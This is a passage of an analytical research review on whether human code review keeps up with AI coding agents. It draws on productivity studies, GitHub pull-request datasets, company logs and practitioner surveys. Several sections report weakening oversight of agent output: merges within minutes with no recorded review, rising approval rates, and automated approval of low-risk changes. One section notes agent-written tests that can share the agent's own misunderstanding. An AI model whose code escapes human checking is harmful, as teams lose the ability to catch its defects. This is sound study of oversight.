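Approving a command only lets the agent continue, and its code may still face review, testing and a release decision. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's productivity gain remains after these later steps. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and recorded when each one started using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, so that undetected AI use in the comparison group would not distort the result.

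The table shows their estimates of activity after a developer adopts all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. From the pattern in the data, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without more human effort to match. At a very high elasticity, a team short of people could use more AI instead. The estimate is close to zero. If AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a team would raise its ratio of AI work to human effort by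 only about 2.5%.

A simplified version of the model with a single stage shows how tight this limit is. Let A be the amount of code arriving from AI and H the human effort available to deal with it, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If the two inputs were perfect substitutes, the same increase in A would raise output by 90%. The equal weights are invented, and the full model chains several stages, but the ceiling is a general feature of that model. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* raises the question of whether this is a lasting limit on software engineering or only a sign that organisations haven't yet adapted to agents.

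Demirer and colleagues infer the importance of human effort from the decline in the table, without observing reviewers. Human effort in their model also includes work such as deciding what to build and when to launch it, so the decline doesn't show that reviewers are holding back bad code. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a project that publishes a new version every month can put three times as many changes into each one without releasing more often. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to ship, so some of the gap may close with time.

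Data from four app marketplaces avoid part of this problem. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow, and a larger share failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The earlier example of a team that triples both its changes and its escaped defects depended on whether the extra changes were worth having. So far, few of the extra public apps seem to be worth having.

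### Review at 655 firms

Demirer and colleagues could not see software that companies write for their own use or for business customers. Jellyfish, an engineering analytics firm, collects records from inside such companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) use these records to compare companies before and after they adopt AI tools, using differences in when they adopted them. The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The software author Chris Woodruff gives the paper's main estimates for coding agents in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

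| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed (resolved Jira issues) | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

At these firms, reviews got slower and drew more comments, and people spent more of their working time on them. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour devoted to review rose by 43.4% while labour devoted to coding fell by 22.7%. When Woodruff wrote about these results, he withdrew two claims he had made two days earlier, that most teams rubber-stamp code when AI produces a lot of it and that what they ship breaks more often. People still did most of the reviewing, although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code,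 and Bacchelli and Bird's respondents at Microsoft thought such reviewers gave deeper feedback.

This is the best evidence against the idea that fluent output generally makes reviewers careless, but comment counts and review time are poor measures of scrutiny. Chen and Stratton report in their August abstract that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, and reviewers who read as carefully as before would write more comments on worse code. A longer review may also include days when the author, or the author's agent, is revising the code.

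The bug reports are more informative because they come closer to counting the defects that escape review. If the number of pull requests rises by 35.7% and the number of escaped defects stays the same, the escape rate per change has fallen by about a quarter. In the invented team from the first section, 5% of changes are defective and reviewers catch 60% of those. With 35.7% more changes of the same quality, reviewers would have to catch about 71% of the defective changes to keep the number that escape the same. If the share of defective changes also rose to 6%, they would have to catch about 75%.

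That calculation depends on accurate bug counts. Jira, the firms' tracking system, records only the bugs that people file, and an agent may fix a small one before anyone files it. Users may not report a subtle fault for months. A moderate increase in bugs can also fail to reach statistical significance. Woodruff cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor measure of outages.

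He nevertheless sees the growing queue as proof that review works. Pull requests rose 35.7% while completed tasks rose 13.7%, and he argues that reviewers account for the gap because they catch problems and send the code back. They may account for some of it, but the same gap would appear if programmers now made about 19% more pull requests for each task, whether or not reviewers found problems in them.

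Woodruff's worry about what managers will do next is better supported. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. The projection depends on many assumptions, but it gives companies a strong reason to shorten the review queue. They could do so by making changes smaller and tests better, or by approving more changes without anyone reading them. As Woodruff points out, both would look the same on a dashboard that tracks time to approval.

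The effect on review also seems to depend on the kind of tool. Jellyfish's *AI Use in Engineering Up 260% YoY* covers GitHub Copilot users up to mid-June 2025, mostly before agents that write whole pull requests were widely used. In that data, AI was associated with about five hours less review time per pull request, and bug fixes made up 8% to 9% of pull requests however much AI a company used. Spinellis's argument may explain why review got slower with agents. Programmers using autocomplete still need to understand the change as its authors, whereas agents leave more of that work to the reviewer.

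### Meta's growing changes

The Meta figures that Houck cites appear in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). In a year, lines of code per change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. They don't say by how much, but some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

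The median Google developer in the 2018 study spent 2.6 hours a week on review. Reading 3.1 times as many lines at the same speed would take that developer about 8 hours a week. Meta responded by letting software approve some low-risk changes, which leaves people with less to read.

The Meta figures show that review has fallen behind, but not that people read less carefully, since a late review can still be thorough. Adams and colleagues also present the growth as their reason for building the approval system. They publish no data on how many comments reviewers wrote or how many defects reviewers found before and after the system was introduced.

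### One company under a target

The most detailed record of what reviewers did comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's logs on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company made 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

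Over the study period, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives rough review counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to make.

| | Before | After |
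|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

By this estimate, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew much faster. He and his colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about 3 pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It is as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of close attention and gave the additional changes whatever was left. A silent approval can follow careful reading, as at Google, but it is hard to see how reviewers with twice the load and longer changes could have kept reading that carefully.

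The average number of comments can rise even as more changes get none, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in comments at Chen and Stratton's firms. If 39 of 100 changes get three comments each, the average is about 1.2. If only 21 get comments, but each of those gets eight, the average is about 1.7. Something like this may have happened at the company, because He and colleagues also found that the average number of comments on a developer's pull requests rose after management announced its target. Reviewers at the typical firm in the Harvard study may therefore be reading some changes more closely and others hardly at all. They may also be under less pressure than reviewers at a company whose management has set a public target.

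Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, in which a team undoes a change it has already merged, rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level per developer, but pull requests grew by more, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of them than before. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether agents were clearing a backlog of old bugs or people were repairing new ones that review had missed, because they had no records linking fixes to the code that caused the bugs. They did find that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

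Reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code just because it looked good. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. The decline in human review therefore seems to result from volume and the company's decision late in the period to approve some changes automatically. However, the comparison might not detect a general decline in reviewers' care. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so if months of polished code had made reviewers less watchful, they would probably have checked the few human-written changes less carefully too.

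## Public records of how people review coding agents

GitHub keeps a public record of every pull request to an open project, including who commented, who approved it and when it was merged. Researchers can use these records to follow the same reviewers for months and to compare agents' work with people's in the same projects. In 2026, several groups did so and reached opposite conclusions about whether human review of agents is weakening, largely because they counted different things.

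### The AIDev dataset

Most of these studies use *AIDev*, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It covers 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Collection stopped on 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of the pull requests, the dataset also includes comments, review verdicts and the code changes. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users and a rough measure of popularity.

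AIDev recognises agents by their bot accounts, labels that their platforms add, and details in the commits, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Copilot and Devin have their own GitHub accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person who launched them, as Daniel Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. A researcher who looks only at account names will therefore see a person as the author of some agents' pull requests.

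For comparison, the dataset includes about 6,600 pull requests labeled as human. They come from the more popular projects, those with at least 500 stars, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an earlier description of AIDev.

Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the smaller set and Claude Code only 1.4%, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). The set also covers only agents from the first seven months of 2025, which were much weaker than current ones. A later version of AIDev runs to March 2026, but *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that the share of pull requests without file lists grew to about 66% by the final month, because GitHub does not supply the lists for very large changes. The study used pull requests from June and July 2025 instead.

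### Reviewers who approved more as they went on

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether people become more lenient with agents as they gain experience reviewing them. They selected the 400 people in AIDev who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews. Then they put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
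|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, but only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

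Agents might have improved over those months, so the researchers ran a regression for each reviewer to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. But a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and the median reviewer had written only 17 reviews, so there was little data to separate the two effects. The researchers also found that the typical agent pull request did not get smaller. Smaller changes therefore don't explain the increase in approvals, but the quality of the changes could still have improved.

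Yu and colleagues' most informative check looked at reviews of human pull requests in the same repositories. The approval rate for agents' work rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for people's work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient in general. But habituation to agents doesn't obviously explain the fall of almost nine points for human work, which suggests that approval rates can change a lot for other reasons. The comparison group was also contaminated. For *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 of AIDev's human pull requests because automated accounts or AI agents had written them. Yu and colleagues report using 6,618, apparently the full set before any such cleaning, so about 16% of their "human" work may not have been human.

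The rise also differed between agents. It was 9.1 percentage points for Copilot (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), while the intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor included zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin each rose by about nine or ten points. This suggests that the reviewers had changed or all three agents had improved, rather than that one agent had improved more than the others.

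Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

1. Reviewers calibrated their trust to code that had usually been good.
2. Reviewers had too much to do. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and a reviewer with a long queue may settle for approval.
3. Habituation made reviewers look less closely.

They favour habituation over trust as the explanation because the more people's approval rates rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that trust would have led people to approve more while inspecting the code as thoroughly as before, but that doesn't follow.

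A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also put less effort into checking its work, and reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better. Approvals usually come with fewer comments than objections, so approvals and comment counts would tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause.

A small change in how reviewers record approvals can raise the approval rate and lower the average number of comments, even if nobody reads less carefully. Suppose reviewers write 100 reviews of agents' work, with 28 approvals and 101 inline comments. They then start clicking "approve" on simple changes that they used to merge without a formal review, which adds 25 approvals and no comments. The approval rate rises from 28% to 42.4% (53 of 125), and the average number of inline comments per review falls from 1.01 to 0.81. Yu and colleagues found almost exactly these changes.

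Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so the agents may have earned reviewers' trust. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examined agents' attempts to make programs run faster, found a pattern consistent with this. Repositories accepted 37% of these fixes from an agent that was new to them, but 70% once they had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. However, projects that merge nearly everything also reach 20 merges quickly, which could produce the same pattern. Repositories that had merged more than 91% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merged fixes had no third-party review. The sample of 400 reviewers may be skewed in a similar way, because people who found agents useless could have given up on them before their tenth review.

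### Fewer merges without any review

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in an analysis they ran before building their causal theory. They sampled 3,000 repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, retrieved 2,860 of them, and collected their pull requests up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests.

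This does not directly contradict Yu and colleagues, who studied the verdicts people gave when they did review. The share of changes that get a review can rise while the reviews become more favourable. In the invented example, the reviewers' 25 extra approvals would raise both review coverage and the approval rate. The periods also barely overlap, since the AIDev records that Yu and colleagues used end in July 2025, when the unreviewed share was still high.

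The rate may also have fallen without any project changing its habits. Suppose solo projects merge 90% of agents' pull requests without review and team projects merge 10%. If each kind of project receives half of the pull requests, the overall rate is 50%. If many more teams then start using agents and solo projects' share of the pull requests drops to 5%, the overall rate falls to 14%.

This could explain part of the trend, because the median project had an unreviewed rate near zero in every month, so a minority of projects produced the high early figure. The share of projects that merged all of their agent pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, possibly because careless projects improved or because more careful ones joined them.

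Projects that merged some work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human work, the figures varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. If so, projects skip some reviews deliberately, much as Laycock recommends, rather than through inattention.

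### Whether the person who launched the agent is a reviewer

When a programmer asks an agent for a change and then checks the result, it is unclear whether she is reviewing somebody else's work or rereading her own. Agarwal and colleagues show that one of their main findings reverses depending on how this question is answered. The table gives the average share of a project's merged pull requests in each category.

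| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who launched the agent counts as the author, only the last two rows are independent review, which covers 25.4% of agents' work and 48.0% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, the person who launched it is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents' work rises to 65.5%. Depending on the definition, independent review is either about half as common for agents' work as for people's or much more common.

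Spinellis's argument concerns how many people understand the code, which neither figure quite measures. A colleague who carefully reviews a person's code is the second to understand it, but the person who launched an agent may be the first to read its code. At least two people engaged with 48.0% of the human pull requests, compared with at most 25.4% of the agents'. However, someone can take part in a review without understanding the code, and the person who launched the agent may have read its code closely before the pull request existed, which GitHub would not record.

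The same ambiguity affects the habituation study. GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests opened from their own accounts, so someone who launches Codex usually cannot approve its work, but someone who assigns a task to Copilot often can. This may be why 241 of the repeat reviewers had reviewed Copilot often enough for a separate analysis and only 51 had for Codex, although Codex had opened more than four times as many pull requests. If many of the Copilot reviewers had assigned the tasks themselves, they may have approved more because they had learned to choose suitable tasks and describe them clearly. That would lower p even if the reviewers' attention didn't change.

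### Comments addressed to people and to bots

Duma and colleagues separated comments by people from comments by bots. They also compared agents' and people's work in repositories that had both. The table shows their counts as shares of all pull requests in each group.

| | Agents' work, all repositories | Agents' work, repositories with both | People's work, repositories with both |
|---|---|---|---|
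| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review recorded | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review (previous two rows) | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In repositories that had both agent and human work to compare, people took part in about 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones. The overall figures for agents, in the first column, are lower because they include other repositories, where 74% of agent pull requests had no review. Overall, 61% had no review and people took part in only 16%. The low overall rate therefore reflects where agents were working more than how people treat an agent's code when it appears alongside a colleague's.

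Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if somebody had approved it. They seem to have left out the 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 inline comments that AIDev stores separately, because their total of 39,122 comments equals its number of general discussion comments. Russo found that 24.2% of the same 33,596 pull requests had a formal review, and 39.7% had a review or comment from an account other than the author's, including bots.

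In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 26% of human comments on the agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, which Duma and colleagues call steering, compared with 1.6% on the human ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 1.4 comments per agent pull request they took part in and 2.4 per human one.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference in scrutiny. The researchers classed a comment as an instruction if it contained an agent's name and a verb such as "fix" or "update". If the colleague in the web shop had asked an agent to fix the fallback to the old database, his comment would have counted as steering, even though he could only have written it after understanding the flaw. Counting every instruction to an agent as a review comment raises the figure for agents' work to 2.0, still below 2.4. The remaining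 category also overcounts review, since it includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

Soualhi and Suleiman came to a different conclusion about how often people review agents' pull requests. Even among outside contributors who could not merge their own changes, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. For example, if people reviewed 72% of human pull requests, they would review about 48% of ag
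pull requests at those lower odds.

One likely reason for the conflict is that Soualhi and Suleiman studied only merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues also included rejected ones. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged if humans wrote them but less likely if agents did. Leaving out rejected pull requests therefore removes many of the agents' pull requests that people had discussed, which would create a gap in the direction Soualhi and Suleiman found.

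Two datasets from the same two months can show opposite patterns. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agents' changes to both a program and the files that control how it is built and deployed. In AIDev, people reviewed these riskier changes more often than changes to the program alone (53.1% against 47.5%). In MOSAIC-3M, another collection of agent pull requests, people reviewed the riskier changes less often (36.2% against 52.5%).

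### Duplicate code and milder reactions

Counts of reviews and comments don't show whether reviewers missed anything. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing this in *More Code, Less Reuse* by looking for a specific fault, code that repeats what the project already has. For example, an agent might write a new function for loading the web shop's settings without noticing that one exists. Both functions would work, so the tests would pass, but a programmer who later fixed a bug in one might not know about the other.

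The researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. They compared every new function in a pull request with the functions already in the project and scored the pull request by its closest match. In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, the average score was 0.29 for pull requests by agents and 0.15 for those by people.

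Scoring by the closest match puts longer pull requests at a disadvantage. If each new function has a 10% chance of closely resembling an existing one, a pull request with two new functions has a 19% chance of containing a close match, and one with ten has a 65% chance. Some of the gap could therefore come from agents adding more functions per pull request. The result also comes from a single project.

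Huang and colleagues then used software to classify the emotions in review comments across Python projects. Comments on human work showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise, while those on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so duplicated code builds up unnoticed.

The two findings don't establish that. The researchers measured duplication in one project and emotion across many, and they did not check whether reviewers had overlooked the duplicate functions. A calm comment can also be thorough. People may see no point in getting angry with a bot. The emotion-detection software will also classify an instruction such as "fix the failing test" as neutral, so the steering that Duma and colleagues found could account for some of the milder tone.

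Reviewers sometimes look beyond the changed lines. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 inline comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one case, an agent was editing documentation, and a reviewer pointed it to a function in a file it had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many such references. But these comments show only the connections that reviewers noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed.

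### Differences between repositories

Agents do not work in a random selection of projects, so differences between agents' and people's pull requests may come from differences between the projects that receive them. After accounting for features such as the size of the change, the agent and the project's popularity, Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stayed open lay between repositories. For whether a pull request drew any review or comment, the share was 78% on his model's scale. Whether anyone comments on an agent's work therefore depends largely on the project's habits.

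The repository's effect on waiting time was larger for agents' pull requests than for people's in the same 280 repositories. A typical wait in an average repository was several hours. In a repository slower by one standard deviation, it was about 2.8 times as long for agents' work and 2.2 times as long for people's. Russo could not identify the reason for this difference. Project owners and members launched 43.8% of agent pull requests and wrote 27.8% of human ones, but this explained little of the difference in waiting times. Few projects had written rules for agents' contributions, so he could not test whether such rules matter.

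Comparisons between agents are particularly risky. Of the 392 repositories in one of Russo's analyses, 285 had received pull requests from only one of the five agents. If Copilot's pull requests get more lenient reviews than Codex's, the cause could therefore be the agents or the projects.

Reviews also vary with a project's popularity and size. Farrag cites research by Bhavnagri showing that more popular projects merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests. In Farrag's own data, the odds that a reviewer mentioned existing code outside the change were 35% higher in projects with ten times as many code files, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern. Someone who compared agents in small projects with people in large ones could mistake a difference due to project size for an effect of AI.

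Comparing work within the same repository removes many of these problems, but the work counted as human may still include some done by AI. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) concludes that a significant amount of agents' activity leaves no trace that researchers can detect. Agents may be producing a growing share of the pull requests submitted under people's names, which would make the two groups look more alike over time. This could partly explain the convergence that Agarwal and colleagues found by early 2026.

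### Claims that hold up under different counts

Projects merge agents' work faster than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found this in every month, although both took longer over time. The median time rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026 for agents' work, and from about five hours to eight for human work. Russo also found a gap within the same repositories. People or automatic rules merged 9.6% of agent pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Two minutes is too short to review a substantial change from scratch, so some of the agents' code probably went in unread unless the person who launched the agent had read it beforehand.

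If the person who launched the agent counts as the first participant, a second person is also less likely to take part when an agent wrote the code. Agarwal and colleagues still found this gap when they compared agents' and people's work within 1,553 projects. Raida (2026) likewise found in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* that one person usually oversees an agent's pull request alone.

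The evidence on discussion is more mixed. Half of the agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no review comments, compared with 38% of the human ones, and Duma and colleagues found fewer human comments on agents' work even after people had joined the review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. He and colleagues also found slightly more human comments on AI-written changes. Agents' work may be more likely to get no discussion, but take more of it when someone does engage.

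The claim that people review agents' work less often than human work is fairly weak, because the result depends on whether researchers include rejected pull requests, which repositories they choose and whether they count a silent approval as a review. The claims about trends are weaker still, because neither rising approval nor falling rates of unreviewed merges shows how carefully people read. To test whether reviewers are becoming less careful, researchers could follow a fixed group of people and projects, record silent merges as well as formal reviews, and trace later bugs back to the changes that introduced them, as Bavota and Russo did for human code. They could then compare the share of faulty changes each reviewer let through early and late in their experience with agents.

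## What practitioners report: surveys and incidents

GitHub's records show what reviewers clicked and wrote, but not why they approved a change or how sure they were. In 2026, several research groups asked reviewers directly. People often describe their own habits inaccurately, so the answers are better evidence of the standards reviewers believe in than of how closely they read.

### Higher standards for AI-written changes

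For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. They answered matching questions about human-written pull requests and ones generated mainly by AI. Before approving an AI-written pull request, 61.1% said they required more evidence than for a human-written one, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less.

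| Share of respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Are satisfied once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Are satisfied once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve despite the doubt and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
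| Pause the review if ownership of the change is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The "doubt" in this survey was mild. The researchers asked what people do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time they have.

Respondents named about three ways of verifying difficult logic whether or not AI wrote the code, but the mix differed. With AI-written code, more of them ran or inspected the tests (65.0% against 52.1%), and more rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). Fewer asked for clarification (50.0% against 70.9%), perhaps because the person who prompted the agent often can't explain its choices.

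They therefore used tests more but were less willing to approve a change because it passed them. This is reasonable if the agent also wrote the tests, because the same misunderstanding of the task can then affect both the code and the tests. An agent that thought the web shop's program should start no matter what would write a test that checks whether it starts, and the fallback to the old database would pass.

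When the researchers asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 of 225 people described them as harder. Of those, 40.5% mentioned the AI's lack of context about the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. The question invited complaints, so these figures don't measure how widespread the problems are.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers other answers from the same 239 people. The researchers asked whether they would accept a change without more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For a simple clean-up, 86.2% were likely to accept a person's version and 73.6% an AI's. For a reorganisation that was supposed to leave the code's behaviour unchanged, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%, the largest gap among the eight kinds of change. Tests can't easily prove that behaviour is unchanged, so reviewers may normally rely on the author's word. The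 question about a person's change always came first, which encourages respondents to contrast the two, and the researchers treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

Almost two-thirds of respondents also said they defer or skip an AI-written pull request if its description is vague and generic, and about half do so if it is very large and not split into manageable parts. In their written answers, many said they give more time and teaching to contributors who have visibly put in effort. One described AI-written work as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". An audit may catch as many defects as a collaborative review, but the contributor will probably learn less from it.

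### What reviewers have time to do

Murphy-Hill and three co-authors surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026, and interviewed 24 others, most of whom had especially heavy review loads. The table shows how often survey respondents encountered various problems compared with before AI-assisted coding. The remaining respondents reported no change.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
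|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 49% | 26% |
| The respondent reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The respondent felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted at least half the time. More than half found review more mentally draining than before. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to read a trusted colleague's code less rigorously. He now felt every change needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he couldn't tell how much of it the colleague had written or checked.

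AI review tools have not made the workload feel manageable. Most respondents (82%) had used AI for review, and large majorities thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet users reported slightly more difficulty than non-users in keeping up with the volume of pull requests (a correlation of 0.16). This doesn't show that the tools are useless, because reviewers with too much work have the most reason to adopt them. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day, and his backlog might have been worse without it.

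The interviews and the survey disagreed on some points. Interviewees complained that authors now ignored their comments and repeated mistakes more often, while survey respondents reported, on balance, that both had become less common. Most interviewees were among the busiest reviewers on two large projects, so their accounts may exaggerate the typical experience. The survey is also biased, since only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

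*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool. 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent without knowing every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A team can therefore truthfully report that people review nearly everything, even though much of that review is shallow.

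### How strict reviewers can approve more

These answers seem to conflict with some of the GitHub records, in which repeat reviewers approved agents' work more often over time. Other records fit the answers better, such as the longer reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms. But even the reviewers whose approval rates rose could sincerely hold AI to a higher standard.

The question about blocking applies only when a reviewer already has a doubt. The share of all changes that reviewers block for this reason is

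share blocked = share that raise a doubt × share of doubts that lead to a block

Suppose reviewers have doubts about 30% of human-written changes but only 10% of polished AI changes. Both figures are invented for illustration. If reviewers block 19.4% of the human-written changes they doubt, as in the survey, and 43.9% of the AI changes they doubt, they block 5.8% of all human-written changes and 4.4% of all AI changes. They let a larger share of the AI changes through, even though they are much stricter when they have a doubt. This survey therefore can't settle whether surface plausibility lowers scrutiny, because respondents can report how they handle their doubts but not the errors they never suspected.

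The type of change also matters. Most respondents were willing to accept an AI's simple clean-up without further explanation, so if agents do a lot of clean-ups, even strict reviewers will approve a lot of their work. Many respondents in the larger survey also said they fell short of their own standards when they ran out of time.

Some respondents may have overstated their caution, since few professionals like to admit that they approve code without reviewing it carefully. In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, telling engineers that AI had helped write a piece of code made no detectable difference to their ratings, whereas 64.9% of survey respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. Both findings could be accurate if people distrust AI-written pull requests in general, partly because they are often large and badly explained, but judge a short, readable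 piece of code on its merits.

### A theory assembled from opinions

Agarwal and colleagues offer a causal theory as one explanation of how these findings are related. They began with 4,838 labels for practitioners' opinions, drawn from one neutral reading, one critical of AI and one favourable to it. They turned these into a diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships, in most of which more of one factor leads to more or less of another.

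The diagram centres on review depth, which is roughly what this report calls scrutiny. A heavier workload reduces review depth because people skim and because tired people lose the motivation to review well. Surface plausibility also reduces it, and scepticism increases it. One practitioner reads AI code as if it came from a junior developer who is "super confident, but only moderately competent".

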